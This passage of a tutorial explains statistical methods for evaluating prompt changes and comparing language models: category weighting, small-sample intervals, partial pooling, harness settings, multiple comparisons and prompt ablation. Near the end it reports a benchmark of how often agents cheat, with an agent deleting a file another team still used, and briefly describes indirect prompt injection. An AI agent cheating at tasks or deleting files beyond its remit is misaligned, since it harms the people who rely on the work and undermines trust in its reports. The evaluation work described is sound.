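| Unanswerable questions | −11.3 | 8% | −0.9 | 30% | −3.4 |
| Requests to refuse | +1.7 | 2% | +0.0 | 5% | +0.1 |
| **Overall** | | | **+4.1** | | **+0.4** |

The prompts and answers are the same in both cases, but almost all of the gain disappears when customers ask many questions that the documents can't answer. If the other three categories stay in the same proportion to each other as in the first mix, the new prompt is worse overall than the old one once unanswerable questions exceed about a third of traffic.

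Weighting also changes the standard error. When categories have no items in common, the variance of the weighted change is Σ w_j² Var(d_j). For the first mix, the standard error is 2.2 points, compared with 1.9 for the unweighted suite. It is larger because the 160 billing items account for 70 percent of the weight. The 95 percent interval for the first mix runs from −0.1 to +8.3 points.

A traffic forecast can be wrong. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the software engineering term *operational profile* for the mix of requests a system will receive. Its method lets an assessor enter each category's share as a probability distribution instead of a fixed number, so uncertainty about future use widens the final interval. A simpler check is to recalculate the result for a few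 plausible mixes, as in the table.

The weights can also change how models rank. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined 16 image models and found that a model with a poor overall rank can come first when certain tasks get more weight. In an example from *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 47 percent of 1,257 coding questions right and 84 percent of 6,768 reasoning questions. Its overall score is about 78 percent if every question counts equally and about 66 percent if the two fields count equally. Neither overall score is much use to a company whose users mostly want code.

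Weighting by traffic also treats all failures as equally bad. In the first mix, the new prompt prevents about 5 failures per 100 requests in the other categories and adds 0.9 on unanswerable questions. If an invented answer does more than about five and a half times as much harm as an ordinary failure, the new prompt does more harm than good even in that mix. A team should therefore use the weighted average to estimate the typical user's experience, and check the serious categories separately.

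### Intervals for small categories

The usual 95 percent interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the pass rate, relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. With few items, the approximation can be poor, especially when the pass rate is close to 0 or 100 percent. If an assistant passes all 20 items in a category, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100 to 100 percent.

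In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often the usual confidence intervals contain the true pass rate. They drew true pass rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated thousands of tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items. With 100 items, the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true pass rate only 92.5 percent of the time, and with fewer items they contained it even less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, were also too narrow. Miller's correction for related items didn't solve the problem in small suites either.

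*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* found the same pattern in later simulations. The usual interval contained the true value 69 percent of the time with 15 items and 91 percent with 100. However, 7 of the 12 simulated pass rates were at most 10 percent or at least 90 percent, where the formula is least reliable. On samples from real benchmarks, the figures were 85 percent with 15 items and 95 percent with 100. The usual interval is therefore risky for a category of 15 items, but often adequate for one of 100 with a moderate pass rate.

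The *Wilson interval* is one replacement. The usual formula calculates the standard error from the observed pass rate p̂. Wilson's method instead considers each possible true pass rate p, calculates the standard error that p would imply, and keeps p if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two limits, with z = 1.96, gives

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n).

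A Bayesian alternative is to treat every true pass rate as equally likely before the test, then update those probabilities with the results. After s passes and f failures, the true pass rate follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95 percent of it.

The new help-desk prompt passed 53 of the 60 refusal items, or 88.3 percent. The usual interval runs from 80.2 to 96.5 percent. Wilson's interval and the Bayesian interval from Beta(54, 8) both run from 77.8 to 94.2 percent. Here they are about as wide as the usual interval but lie lower, which matters to a team that wants to know how poorly the assistant might handle refusals. If the assistant had passed all 60 items, Wilson's interval would have run from 94 to 100 percent.

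Miller's paper, which recommends intervals based on the central limit theorem, is mainly about large benchmarks, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that these intervals work well with thousands of items. They give no cutoff because it would depend on the data, and they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large suites. The help desk's results are consistent with both positions. For the old prompt's 320 passes out of 400, the usual interval is 76.1 to 83.9 percent and Wilson's is 75.8 to 83.6, a difference of 0.3 points at each end. For refusals, the two methods' lower limits differ by 2.4 points.

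For the difference between two versions on the same items, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that takes the pairing into account. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* prefers the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to each of the two flip counts and two to the number of items before applying the ordinary paired formula. In its simulations, the worst coverage in any setting was 91.7 percent for Bonett–Price and 89.0 percent for the Bayesian method, which also became less reliable above about 125 items. For the help desk, the Bonett–Price intervals are:

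| Category | Measured change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Billing questions | +2.5 points | −3.2 to +8.1 |
| JSON extraction | +16.0 points | +7.2 to +24.2 |
| Unanswerable questions | −11.3 points | −19.9 to −2.0 |
| Requests to refuse | +1.7 points | −5.4 to +8.7 |

The interval for refusals extends to a loss of 5 points, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. Each interval is also calculated as if its category were the only one tested. To be 95 percent confident in all four intervals at once, the team can use Šidák's method and calculate each at a confidence level of 0.95^(1/4), or 98.7 percent. The interval for unanswerable questions then widens to between −22.3 and +0.4 points. It now just includes zero, which is consistent with the corrected two-sided p-value of 0.067.

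### Borrowing strength from other categories

A small category can also borrow information from larger ones. *Partial pooling* assumes that a system's pass rates in different categories are related, and moves each category's estimate towards the average of all of them. Categories with few items move the most. In a common version, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also use, the estimate for a category with s passes in n items is

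(s + νμ) / (n + ν),

where μ is the average across categories and ν is the strength of the pooling. The formula treats the average as if it were ν extra items. At ν = 0, every category stands alone, and as ν grows, they all approach the same value.

Partial pooling can make a noisy estimate more stable, but it can also hide a real failure. For the help desk's unanswerable questions, for example, μ would be the overall pass rate, which is 80 percent for the old prompt and 83 percent for the new one.

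| Strength of pooling | Old prompt | New prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ν = 0) | 85.0% | 73.8% | −11.3 points |
| Weak (ν = 20) | 84.0% | 75.6% | −8.4 points |
| Strong (ν = 200) | 81.4% | 80.4% | −1.1 points |

With strong pooling, the regression almost disappears, because the method cannot distinguish damage caused by the prompt from bad luck. In practice, a *hierarchical model* estimates ν from the data and pools less if the categories differ a lot. But four categories are too few to show reliably how much categories tend to differ, so the result can depend heavily on the *prior*, the analyst's assumption about ν before seeing the data.

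A simulation by Longjohn and colleagues shows how much a prior can influence a result. Models A and B took three tests, with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Each model had a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly, except that B's chance was 52.5 percent on the smallest test. A bootstrap interval didn't show a difference between the models, but a hierarchical model correctly showed that B was better. However, its prior had as much weight as about 4,000 questions per test and was centred on 50 percent for A and 52.5 percent for B, so the analysts had effectively supplied the answer. If B had got only 60 of the 200 questions right on the smallest test, this prior would have raised its estimated accuracy from 30 percent to about 51 percent.

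Luettgau and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, make the strongest case for hierarchical models. They argue that these models give stable estimates from fewer than 20 results per group, and need no correction for multiple tests because they estimate everything at once. The second claim has some merit, since extreme results are often due to luck and pooling moves them towards the average, but pooling does the same to real failures. In their coding and reasoning example, they used a prior that the two fields would differ very little, by the equivalent of a percentage point or two at a pass rate of 80 percent. Because they had thousands of questions, the prior had little effect on the estimates. A team that used the same prior for a category of 60 items would probably get heavy pooling without intending it.

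Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is also risky. It requires one model's interval to lie entirely inside the other's. When a model has very few results, its interval is wide enough to contain almost any other, so a lack of data could count as evidence that nothing has changed.

Pooling makes more sense for categories that depend on similar abilities. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, for example, pool Python with C++ but keep coding separate from law. Similarly, the help desk might pool billing questions about invoices with those about renewals. It has little reason to pool refusals with JSON extraction, because a prompt change could easily improve one and worsen the other.

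NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) also uses hierarchical models, applying generalized linear mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's ability, and they separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to the same question. They gave narrower intervals than simple averages but require more assumptions, some of which the analyst can check.

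Separating variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question is useful even for a team that doesn't want to pool its categories. NIST found two groups of questions, one on reading small tables and one on judging whether an argument was valid, on which the tested models averaged about 83 percent. Repeated answers to the same question were more consistent for the table questions than for the argument questions, but scores varied more from one table question to another. A team would therefore learn more by adding new table questions and by repeating the argument questions. NIST also found that the difficulty question writers assigned was only weakly related to how hard the models found the questions, so a category that people label "hard" may not be hard for the assistant.

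Other recent studies pool results where data are scarce. *DEPART* (2026) applies a hierarchical model to results by language and benchmark because many combinations have only one trial. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts with similar meanings and assumes the same chance of success throughout a group. This accounts for near-duplicates, but it would also assign a failing item the same chance of success as similar-looking items that pass.

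Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, measured when pooling information helps. They pooled it across questions, not categories, to estimate how often a model would succeed in a long series of attempts. With 5 attempts per question and a target of 60 attempts, pooling cut the average error from 13.7 to 1.4 points on a set of 3,600 science questions, and from 12.9 to 4.8 points on a set of 30 maths problems. Once the number of attempts reached the target, direct calculation was more accurate.

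If a category could block a release, the team should report its direct result first, with the pooled estimate beside it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a study of people who used language models for laboratory tasks, fitted both independent and pooled models to its five tasks. If the two estimates for a category differ widely, the team should write more items for that category before relying on either.

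## How to compare several models on one suite

The fictional help-desk team changed only the prompt, but a comparison between models is harder to control. One provider's interface may keep more of a long conversation than another's, and a prompt refined for one model may work poorly with another.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. It scores a model by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number people needed. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 percent, in November 2026. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and on the standard setup the same model scored 70.3 percent, according to figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra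 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Both scores are correct, but each measures the model together with its setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups using an earlier version of the model. With the standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward during a game. With the "provider adapter", OpenAI's interface also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations (OpenAI calls this compaction). ARC Prize ran both setups at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

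| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
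| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Scores at different reasoning efforts differ by 45 points with the standard harness but by only about 3 with the adapter, so someone who tested only with the adapter would conclude that effort hardly matters. The highest effort also cost the least with both harnesses, probably because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer moves to finish it.

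OpenAI had already found the cause of the gap in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut output to a sixth of what it had been.

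Comparing scores from different setups can overstate the difference between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra's best was 99.9 percent, an apparent gain of 92 points. With the standard harness for both models, the gain is still very large at 55 points, but the other 37 points came from the setup.

### Settings to fix or report

| Setting | How it can change a score | What to record |
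|---|---|---|
| Model version | A provider can change the model behind a name | The dated version, or the exact identifier of downloaded weights |
| Prompt template | Wording, layout and worked examples all matter | The full text the model received |
| Temperature | It affects the average as well as the noise | The value, and the number of answers per item |
| Token limit | It can cut off an answer or drop earlier messages | The limits, and what happens when the model reaches them |
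| Reasoning effort | More thinking can raise the score | The level, and whether the harness keeps earlier reasoning |
| Tools | A model that can run code may solve a different problem | Every tool, and what it can access |
| Answer parser | It can miss a right answer in an unexpected form | The code, and the share of unreadable answers |
| Retries | Another attempt is another chance to pass | The number allowed, and what triggers one |
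| Cost | One model may have bought its lead with more computation | The cost per item or per run |

Retrying a request after a lost connection does no harm, but retrying after a bad answer changes what the pass rate measures. If a model returns valid JSON 80 percent of the time, and its attempts are independent, one retry raises that to 96 percent. The higher figure is misleading unless the product will also retry.

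The parser needs the same care. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) publish their rule for extracting answers to maths problems, along with the exact identifier of each model's weights. Their code looks for a number after "The final answer is" and, if it finds none, takes the last number in the reply. Under this rule, a reply that ends with "39 chocolates, shared between 2 sisters" is read as answering 2.

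Giving every model the same setting doesn't always treat them equally. A limit of 500 output tokens is plenty for a model that answers at once but far too low for one that reasons first. The help desk should hold constant the limits its customers would notice, such as the price and waiting time of a reply, and set the token limit high enough that it rarely cuts a reply off.

Common harnesses help by storing these choices with the test. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness keeps the prompt template, number of worked examples, generation settings and answer-reading rules in a file for each task. HELM separates the questions from the "adaptation" that turns them into prompts, and applies one adaptation to all models. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, builds a task from a dataset, a solver (the prompts, tools and steps that produce an answer) and a scorer, and logs the settings and the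 whole exchange. Users can override the defaults in all three, so to make a score reproducible, a team has to record the harness's name, its version and every option the team changed.

### How much the format of a prompt matters

Research in 2023 and 2024 suggested that models are highly sensitive to prompt format. Sclar and colleagues found that changing surface features of prompts, such as separators and spacing, shifted one Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Długosz and colleagues summarise this and later work as showing that the effect doesn't depend on a model's family or size.

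Part of the effect came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua and colleagues reported that strict answer matching and scores based on token probabilities often rejected right answers that were worded unexpectedly. When a judge model scored the answers instead, the results varied much less from prompt to prompt, and the ranking of models was more stable. This is reassuring for a team that wants to know which model understands its billing rules, but less so for a team testing JSON extraction, where a right answer in the wrong form is a failure because the next program can't read it.

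The GSM-Symbolic benchmark shows how the effects of format, scoring and chance can be confused in a claim about many models. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school maths problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 variants of each, with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, which consistently did worse on the 5,000 variants than on the originals, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

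Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of those models, all with downloadable weights and between 2 and 27 billion parameters. For each one, they fitted the equation

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + bV + t_j,

where p is the chance of a right answer, V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and t_j is the difficulty of template j. The coefficient b therefore measures whether variants are harder than originals from the same template. To estimate its uncertainty, they resampled the templates 2,000 times. The change was significant for only 8 of the 20 models, even without a correction for running 20 tests.

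They also found that the variants contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues gave each question a "number load", the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. A question containing 15 and 21 has a load of 2.5, and one containing 150 and 210 has 4.5. After they added this load to the equation, the effect of the variants was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Those models may have had more trouble with arithmetic than with unfamiliar wording.

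Next they gave the eight models four other prompt formats. Two reworded the worked examples in plain language, and two asked for a Python function to do the calculation. Five of the eight models showed no significant effect in any of the new formats. Microsoft's phi-2 still showed one in both plain-language formats but not in either code format, which again suggests that arithmetic was the trouble. Meta's Llama 3 8B became much less accurate in the plain-language formats and returned many empty answers. Even a lenient judge would mark an empty answer wrong, so a comparison using either of those formats would have ranked Llama well below its place with the original prompt.

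The new study weakens the original claim but doesn't refute it. The other 12 models may have declined by too little for a test with only 100 original problems to detect. A small drop across most models can be real even if few of the individual tests detect it. But every model answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be easy, all the models would appear to decline together. The results for the new formats also need caution, because Długosz and colleagues chose the eight models for their significant first results, and some results picked that way will weaken on any second test.

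### Moving a prompt to another model

Developers have usually spent months fixing a product's prompt on one model. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a change of models at Tursio, a company whose software turns plain-English questions into database queries. Tursio had built the product on GPT-4-32k, which OpenAI then scheduled for shutdown. The old prompts passed all the regression tests on GPT-4-32k, 98 percent on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 percent on GPT-4.5-preview.

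These percentages don't show that the newer models were worse. The team had developed its prompts and tests around GPT-4-32k, which partly explains the old model's perfect score. The paper also doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't judge whether the 0.7-point difference between the two newer models is meaningful.

Even so, a 2 percent loss can hurt a product like this one, which makes 33 model calls for an average query. If each call worked 99.9 percent of the time, and failures were independent, all 33 would work in about 97 percent of queries. If each call worked 99 percent of the time, all 33 would work in only about 72 percent.

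GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally than its predecessor and inferred less. For example, it left out the sorting that a phrase like "over time" implies. Both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5-preview misread a column called TIMES_LATE as a date. GPT-4.5-preview also returned the wrong output format and added remarks, such as "could not find", that the software couldn't process.

Tripathi and colleagues repaired the prompts by stating explicitly what the old model had guessed. The original instruction for extracting filters was three short sentences, plus examples. The new one specifies the exact output format and what to return when there are no filters, tells the model to infer unstated columns, and gives new worked examples. With the rewritten prompts, GPT-4.1 passed all the tests again. The paper reports no score on the rewritten prompts for GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI was also about to withdraw.

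For later changes, the company built a second collection of 110 questions from its customers' queries, in three levels of difficulty. Its procedure has five steps:

1. Run the 110 questions on the new model.
2. Update the prompts behind the failures.
3. Use the developer's prompting guide to decide what to change.
4. Repeat until every question passes.
5. Run the older regression tests, and if any fail, add questions to the collection and start again.

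Tripathi and colleagues say this cut the work from a couple of months to a couple of weeks. But the procedure has no held-out set, so if someone edits prompts until every test passes, the resulting score of 100 percent doesn't show how well the prompts work on new inputs.

### The same prompt for all, or the best prompt for each

ARC Prize argues that testing every model through one minimal interface allows a direct comparison between providers, and that a truly general system should manage without special help. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when OpenAI published its higher scores, ARC Prize replied that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. A shared prompt also takes little work, and it prevents one model from winning because an engineer spent much longer on its prompt than on its rival's.

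OpenAI responds that the generic harness measured a version of the model that hardly anyone uses. Its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its own products keep that reasoning. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its objection is good because a shared setup isn't automatically neutral. Tursio's old prompts, for example, were the same for all three models but favoured the one the company had written them for.

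Whether to test the existing prompt or adapt it to each model depends on the team's decision. If the team has to replace a model by Friday, it should test the existing prompt, since that is what customers will get. If it is choosing a model for the next two years, it should adapt the prompt to each one, because it would do so anyway after buying. I would spend the same number of hours or revisions on each model's prompt, edit on separate development items, and run the finished prompts once on held-out items.

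ARC Prize now publishes both scores with clear labels, and the gap between them shows how much a model depends on a setup that suits it.

### Ranking more than two models

Six models make 15 pairs, and each pair tested is another chance to find a difference that isn't real. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Tests that weren't corrected for multiple comparisons found at least one false difference 19 percent of the time.

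His alternative is to fit one *mixed model* to all the results at once. The score of language model m on question i in subject c is

s = μ + α_m + u_c + δ_i + ε.

Here μ is the overall average, and α_m is how far language model m is above or below it. u_c and δ_i are the difficulty of the subject and of the question, and ε is the remaining variation. The equation is "mixed" because it has a separate fixed value for each language model but treats subjects and questions as random draws from a larger population. The analyst first tests whether all the α values could be equal. If they probably aren't, the analyst compares pairs of models, using a correction for multiple comparisons such as Holm's.

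Mandujano Reyes tried this on six older open models of 6 to 7 billion weights, using 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions in 14 subjects.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 29.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 27.8% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 27.1% |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 25.5% |
| Yi-6B | 25.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 23.8% |

The first test gave a p-value of 0.0005, so the six models were almost certainly not all equal. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, three after Holm's correction of ordinary paired tests, and two in the mixed model. The mixed model gives every pair the same standard error, 1.30 points, so those two must be the pairs with the largest gaps in accuracy, which are Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, each against the last-place model. Mistral-7B-v0.1's lead over Yi-6B narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit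 of 0.0033.

Two models had to differ by about 3.8 points for the difference to count, and neighbours in the table are at most 1.6 points apart. The data therefore support the conclusion that the top two models are better than the bottom one, but very little else about the order, so a leaderboard with six separate ranks would imply differences the data don't support.

The question term δ_i is essential. Mandujano Reyes left it out at first and got a standard error of 1.57 points, about as large as if the models had answered different questions. Including it brought the standard error close to the 1.28 points of an ordinary paired test. For a handful of models on a simple suite, paired tests with Holm's correction will therefore work nearly as well as the mixed model. The mixed model is more useful when the categories differ in size or some results are missing.

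The equation also assumes that a language model's advantage is the same in every subject, because it has no term for a model being strong in law but weak in physics. That assumption would be dangerous for a help desk, where one model could lead on billing and trail on refusals, and a single α would average the two.

### Reporting many models

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on a test of how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the measure as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

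| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Much of this format is worth copying. Gray Swan states whether a low or high number is better, dates its measurements, keeps a log of changes, and releases the data for each model and environment. It keeps the items private so they stay out of training data. It also has a written policy on conflicts of interest, which it needs because it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

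A comparison should give each model's interval next to its rate. Faisal gives 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which is wide enough to make its place among the leading models uncertain, though noise could not plausibly explain the gap between it and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models with the same average over scenarios can also behave very differently. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has a rate of 4 percent, and so does a model that cheats in one of every 25 runs in every scenario. The first model has a specific fault that a developer might fix or a customer might avoid.

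A good rate on this test does not carry over to other tests. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

A report for the help desk could have one row per model, with the pass rate and interval for each of the four categories, the negative and positive flips against the model now in use, the share of unreadable answers, and the cost of the run. Settings that all the models share can go below the table, and any that differ belong in the model's row. A model that the team tested with both the shared prompt and its own prompt gets two rows.

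## How to measure the effect of a prompt change

A comparison of two prompts on the same items can show that the new text changed the results, but not which part of it was responsible. To find out both, the fictional help-desk team works in this order:

1. Write down the intended effect and the categories at risk. The team wants more usable JSON. Unanswerable questions and refusals are at risk, because an instruction to give complete output pulls against admitting ignorance and against declining.
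2. Keep the model version, documents, temperature, token limit and scoring rules as they are.
3. Run the old prompt twice, to measure the noise, and the new prompt on the same items.
4. Count the negative and positive flips in each category, and read the answers behind the negative ones.
5. Remove or add one line at a time to find which line caused which flips.
6. Run the finished prompt once on held-out items.

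Doing the steps in order matters most for step 1. If nobody has named unanswerable questions as a risk beforehand, it is easy to dismiss worse results on them as bad luck once the JSON results look good.

### Five prompts, two models, three suites

Commey tested whether prompt additions that sound like improvements really are. The models were Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, running on a desktop computer at temperature 0, and each of the three suites had 30 cases. The extraction suite asks for JSON with nothing around it. The cited-answer suite supplies a source text and checks the reply for a citation marker and the expected terms. The instruction suite checks sentence counts, exact formats, refusals and the like. Each model answered every case under five prompts:

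- A, the baseline: the task and a minimal system prompt.
- B: the baseline plus a short reminder to follow instructions.
- C: the baseline plus generic rules at the end of the user's message.
- D: the baseline plus a full, "improved" system prompt.
- E: the baseline plus general guidance that explicitly tells the model to keep to JSON only, exact formats and the supplied source.

The table gives the number of cases passed out of 30.

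| Model and suite | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, cited answers | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, cited answers | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The full prompt raised Llama 3's extraction from 0 to 28. Commey sees this mainly as evidence of an inadequate baseline prompt, because replies to it often wrapped the JSON in formatting marks or explanations and so failed the strict check. The generic rules cut Qwen's cited answers from 26 to 9 but raised its extraction from 4 to 22. Its total over the three suites therefore barely changed, from 50 to 48 of 90, and a team looking only at the total would have missed both changes.

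The pass counts alone show that the fall from 26 to 9 was not chance. The baseline failed only four of those cases, so there were at most four positive flips and between 17 and 21 negative ones. Even a split of 21 to 4 has a two-sided McNemar p-value of 0.0009, or about 0.02 after correction for all 24 comparisons with the baseline. Llama 3's fall from 19 to 16 is much weaker evidence, since even three negative flips and no positive ones would give a p-value of 0.25. One of Commey's conclusions, that extra guidance can do harm even when it doesn't conflict with the task, rests on similarly small falls. Under prompt E, Llama 3 lost three cited answers and Qwen lost five, and even five flips in one direction give a p-value of 0.06.

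Commey acknowledges other limits. Each case ran once per prompt, so the results don't measure variation between runs. Many of the cases are synthetic variants of a smaller handwritten set, so they are not independent. Both models are small and quantized, and one person wrote the tasks, prompts and checks. A citation marker doesn't prove that the source supports the answer. The experiment is good evidence that a sensible-looking addition can do serious damage, but it can't show how often this happens with larger models or real requests.

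### Finding the line responsible

Commey's prompts differ by whole blocks of text, so the results can't show which of the generic rules hurt Qwen's performance. A team could find out through *ablation*, which means removing one line at a time and rerunning the suite after each removal.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example of ablation on a single prompt, an arithmetic problem about workers and a puzzle, divided into three parts. The researchers removed each part in turn, sampled five answers, and counted how many differed from the model's usual answer. All five changed when they removed the request to convert the units, but none changed when they removed an instruction to report a smaller number than the calculated one, because the model had been ignoring that instruction. Ablation can find useless lines as well as harmful ones. Anthropic's *An update on recent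 Claude Code quality reports* says that ablation on a much larger scale revealed a 3 percent drop that earlier tests had missed.

Ablation is easy to interpret when each line has the same effect whatever else is in the prompt. Often it doesn't. Suppose the help desk's new prompt added two lines, "Always give a complete answer" and "Leave out remarks and apologies", and that the 80 unanswerable questions gave these passes:

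| | Without "leave out remarks" | With "leave out remarks" |
|---|---|---|
| **Without "complete answer"** | 68 | 67 |
| **With "complete answer"** | 66 | 59 |

When each line is added to the old prompt by itself, the number of passes falls by two for the first line and one for the second, so both look harmless. Removing just the first line from the new prompt raises the number by eight, and removing just the second raises it by seven, so each seems responsible for most of the loss. Most of the loss comes from combining the lines, because an assistant under pressure to be complete can still remark that the documents don't cover the question, unless another line forbids remarks. The size of this *interaction* is the effect of one line when the other is present minus its effect when the other is absent, which here is (59 − 66) − (67 − 68), or −6 passes.

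Removing parts of a prompt one at a time can understate their combined effect. *PRIME* (2026) removed four parts of a prompt for algorithmic problems, including the worked examples and the instructions to verify each step, first separately and then together. With a model of 8 billion weights, the four separate losses added up to about 60 points, the same as the loss from removing all four together. With a model of 120 billion weights, the separate losses added up to 16 points, but removing all four together lowered the score by 39. The larger model could apparently use the remaining parts to make up for a single missing one.

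*Still Not There* (2025) contains a more extreme case, a prompt with five grammar rules for turning Sanskrit verse into prose. The full prompt scored 19.6 on a measure of word overlap with a reference translation. Removing any one rule slightly raised the score, to between 19.6 and 20.9, but removing all five lowered it to 10.0. Someone who read the five single-rule results separately might have deleted every rule. Adding lines one at a time can mislead too. In *Spurious Prompts* (2026), two of seven components lowered accuracy when the researchers added them, yet removing either one from the finished prompt made it do worse.

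A *factorial design* avoids the problem by testing combinations. Four lines, each present or absent, give 16 combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of a coding agent with only eight. It used every combination of three components and included the fourth whenever exactly one or all three of the others were present. This keeps each component's average effect separate from the interactions between pairs, but some of those interactions can't be distinguished from each other.

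Sometimes the lines of a prompt hardly interact. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories sway models that have to apply rules. It crossed two features of the prompt, whether the rules excluded such stories and where the story appeared, and collected 10,473 valid responses from eight models. The two features had average effects of 0.9 and 2.3 percent, and their interaction was 0.8 percent, all negligible.

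For most prompt edits, it is probably enough to remove each new line from the candidate in turn, add each one to the baseline on its own, and test combinations only where the two results disagree. Every line tested adds a comparison to correct for, and 400 items are too few to detect the small effect a single line may have. A team can still read the flipped answers, which often make the cause obvious.

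### Trying several wordings

An engineer who adds "If the documents do not contain the answer, say so" to a prompt is testing both an idea and one wording of it. If the pass rate doesn't improve, the idea may still be good. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a test by Dong and colleagues that gave models several close variants of each task and counted a task as passed only if the model passed every variant. Scores fell by up to 61.8 percent compared with the usual method, and by 18.3 percent for GPT-5, the most robust model. Some fall is inevitable when a model has to pass several times, but these falls are large enough that relying on a single wording is risky.

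To test the idea behind the sentence, the team can write four or five versions, run each on the same items and average the changes. If the effects of different wordings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the result for one wording will typically be about 2 points from the average over all wordings, and the mean of five will be about 0.9 points away. If the team only wants to know whether to use one particular sentence, testing that sentence is enough. But if it tests five and releases the best, that version's score will be too high, as explained below.

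### What happens as instructions accumulate

Teams often fix a failure by adding a line to the prompt, and rarely remove one. Each line may help when it is added, but a long list of instructions is harder to follow.

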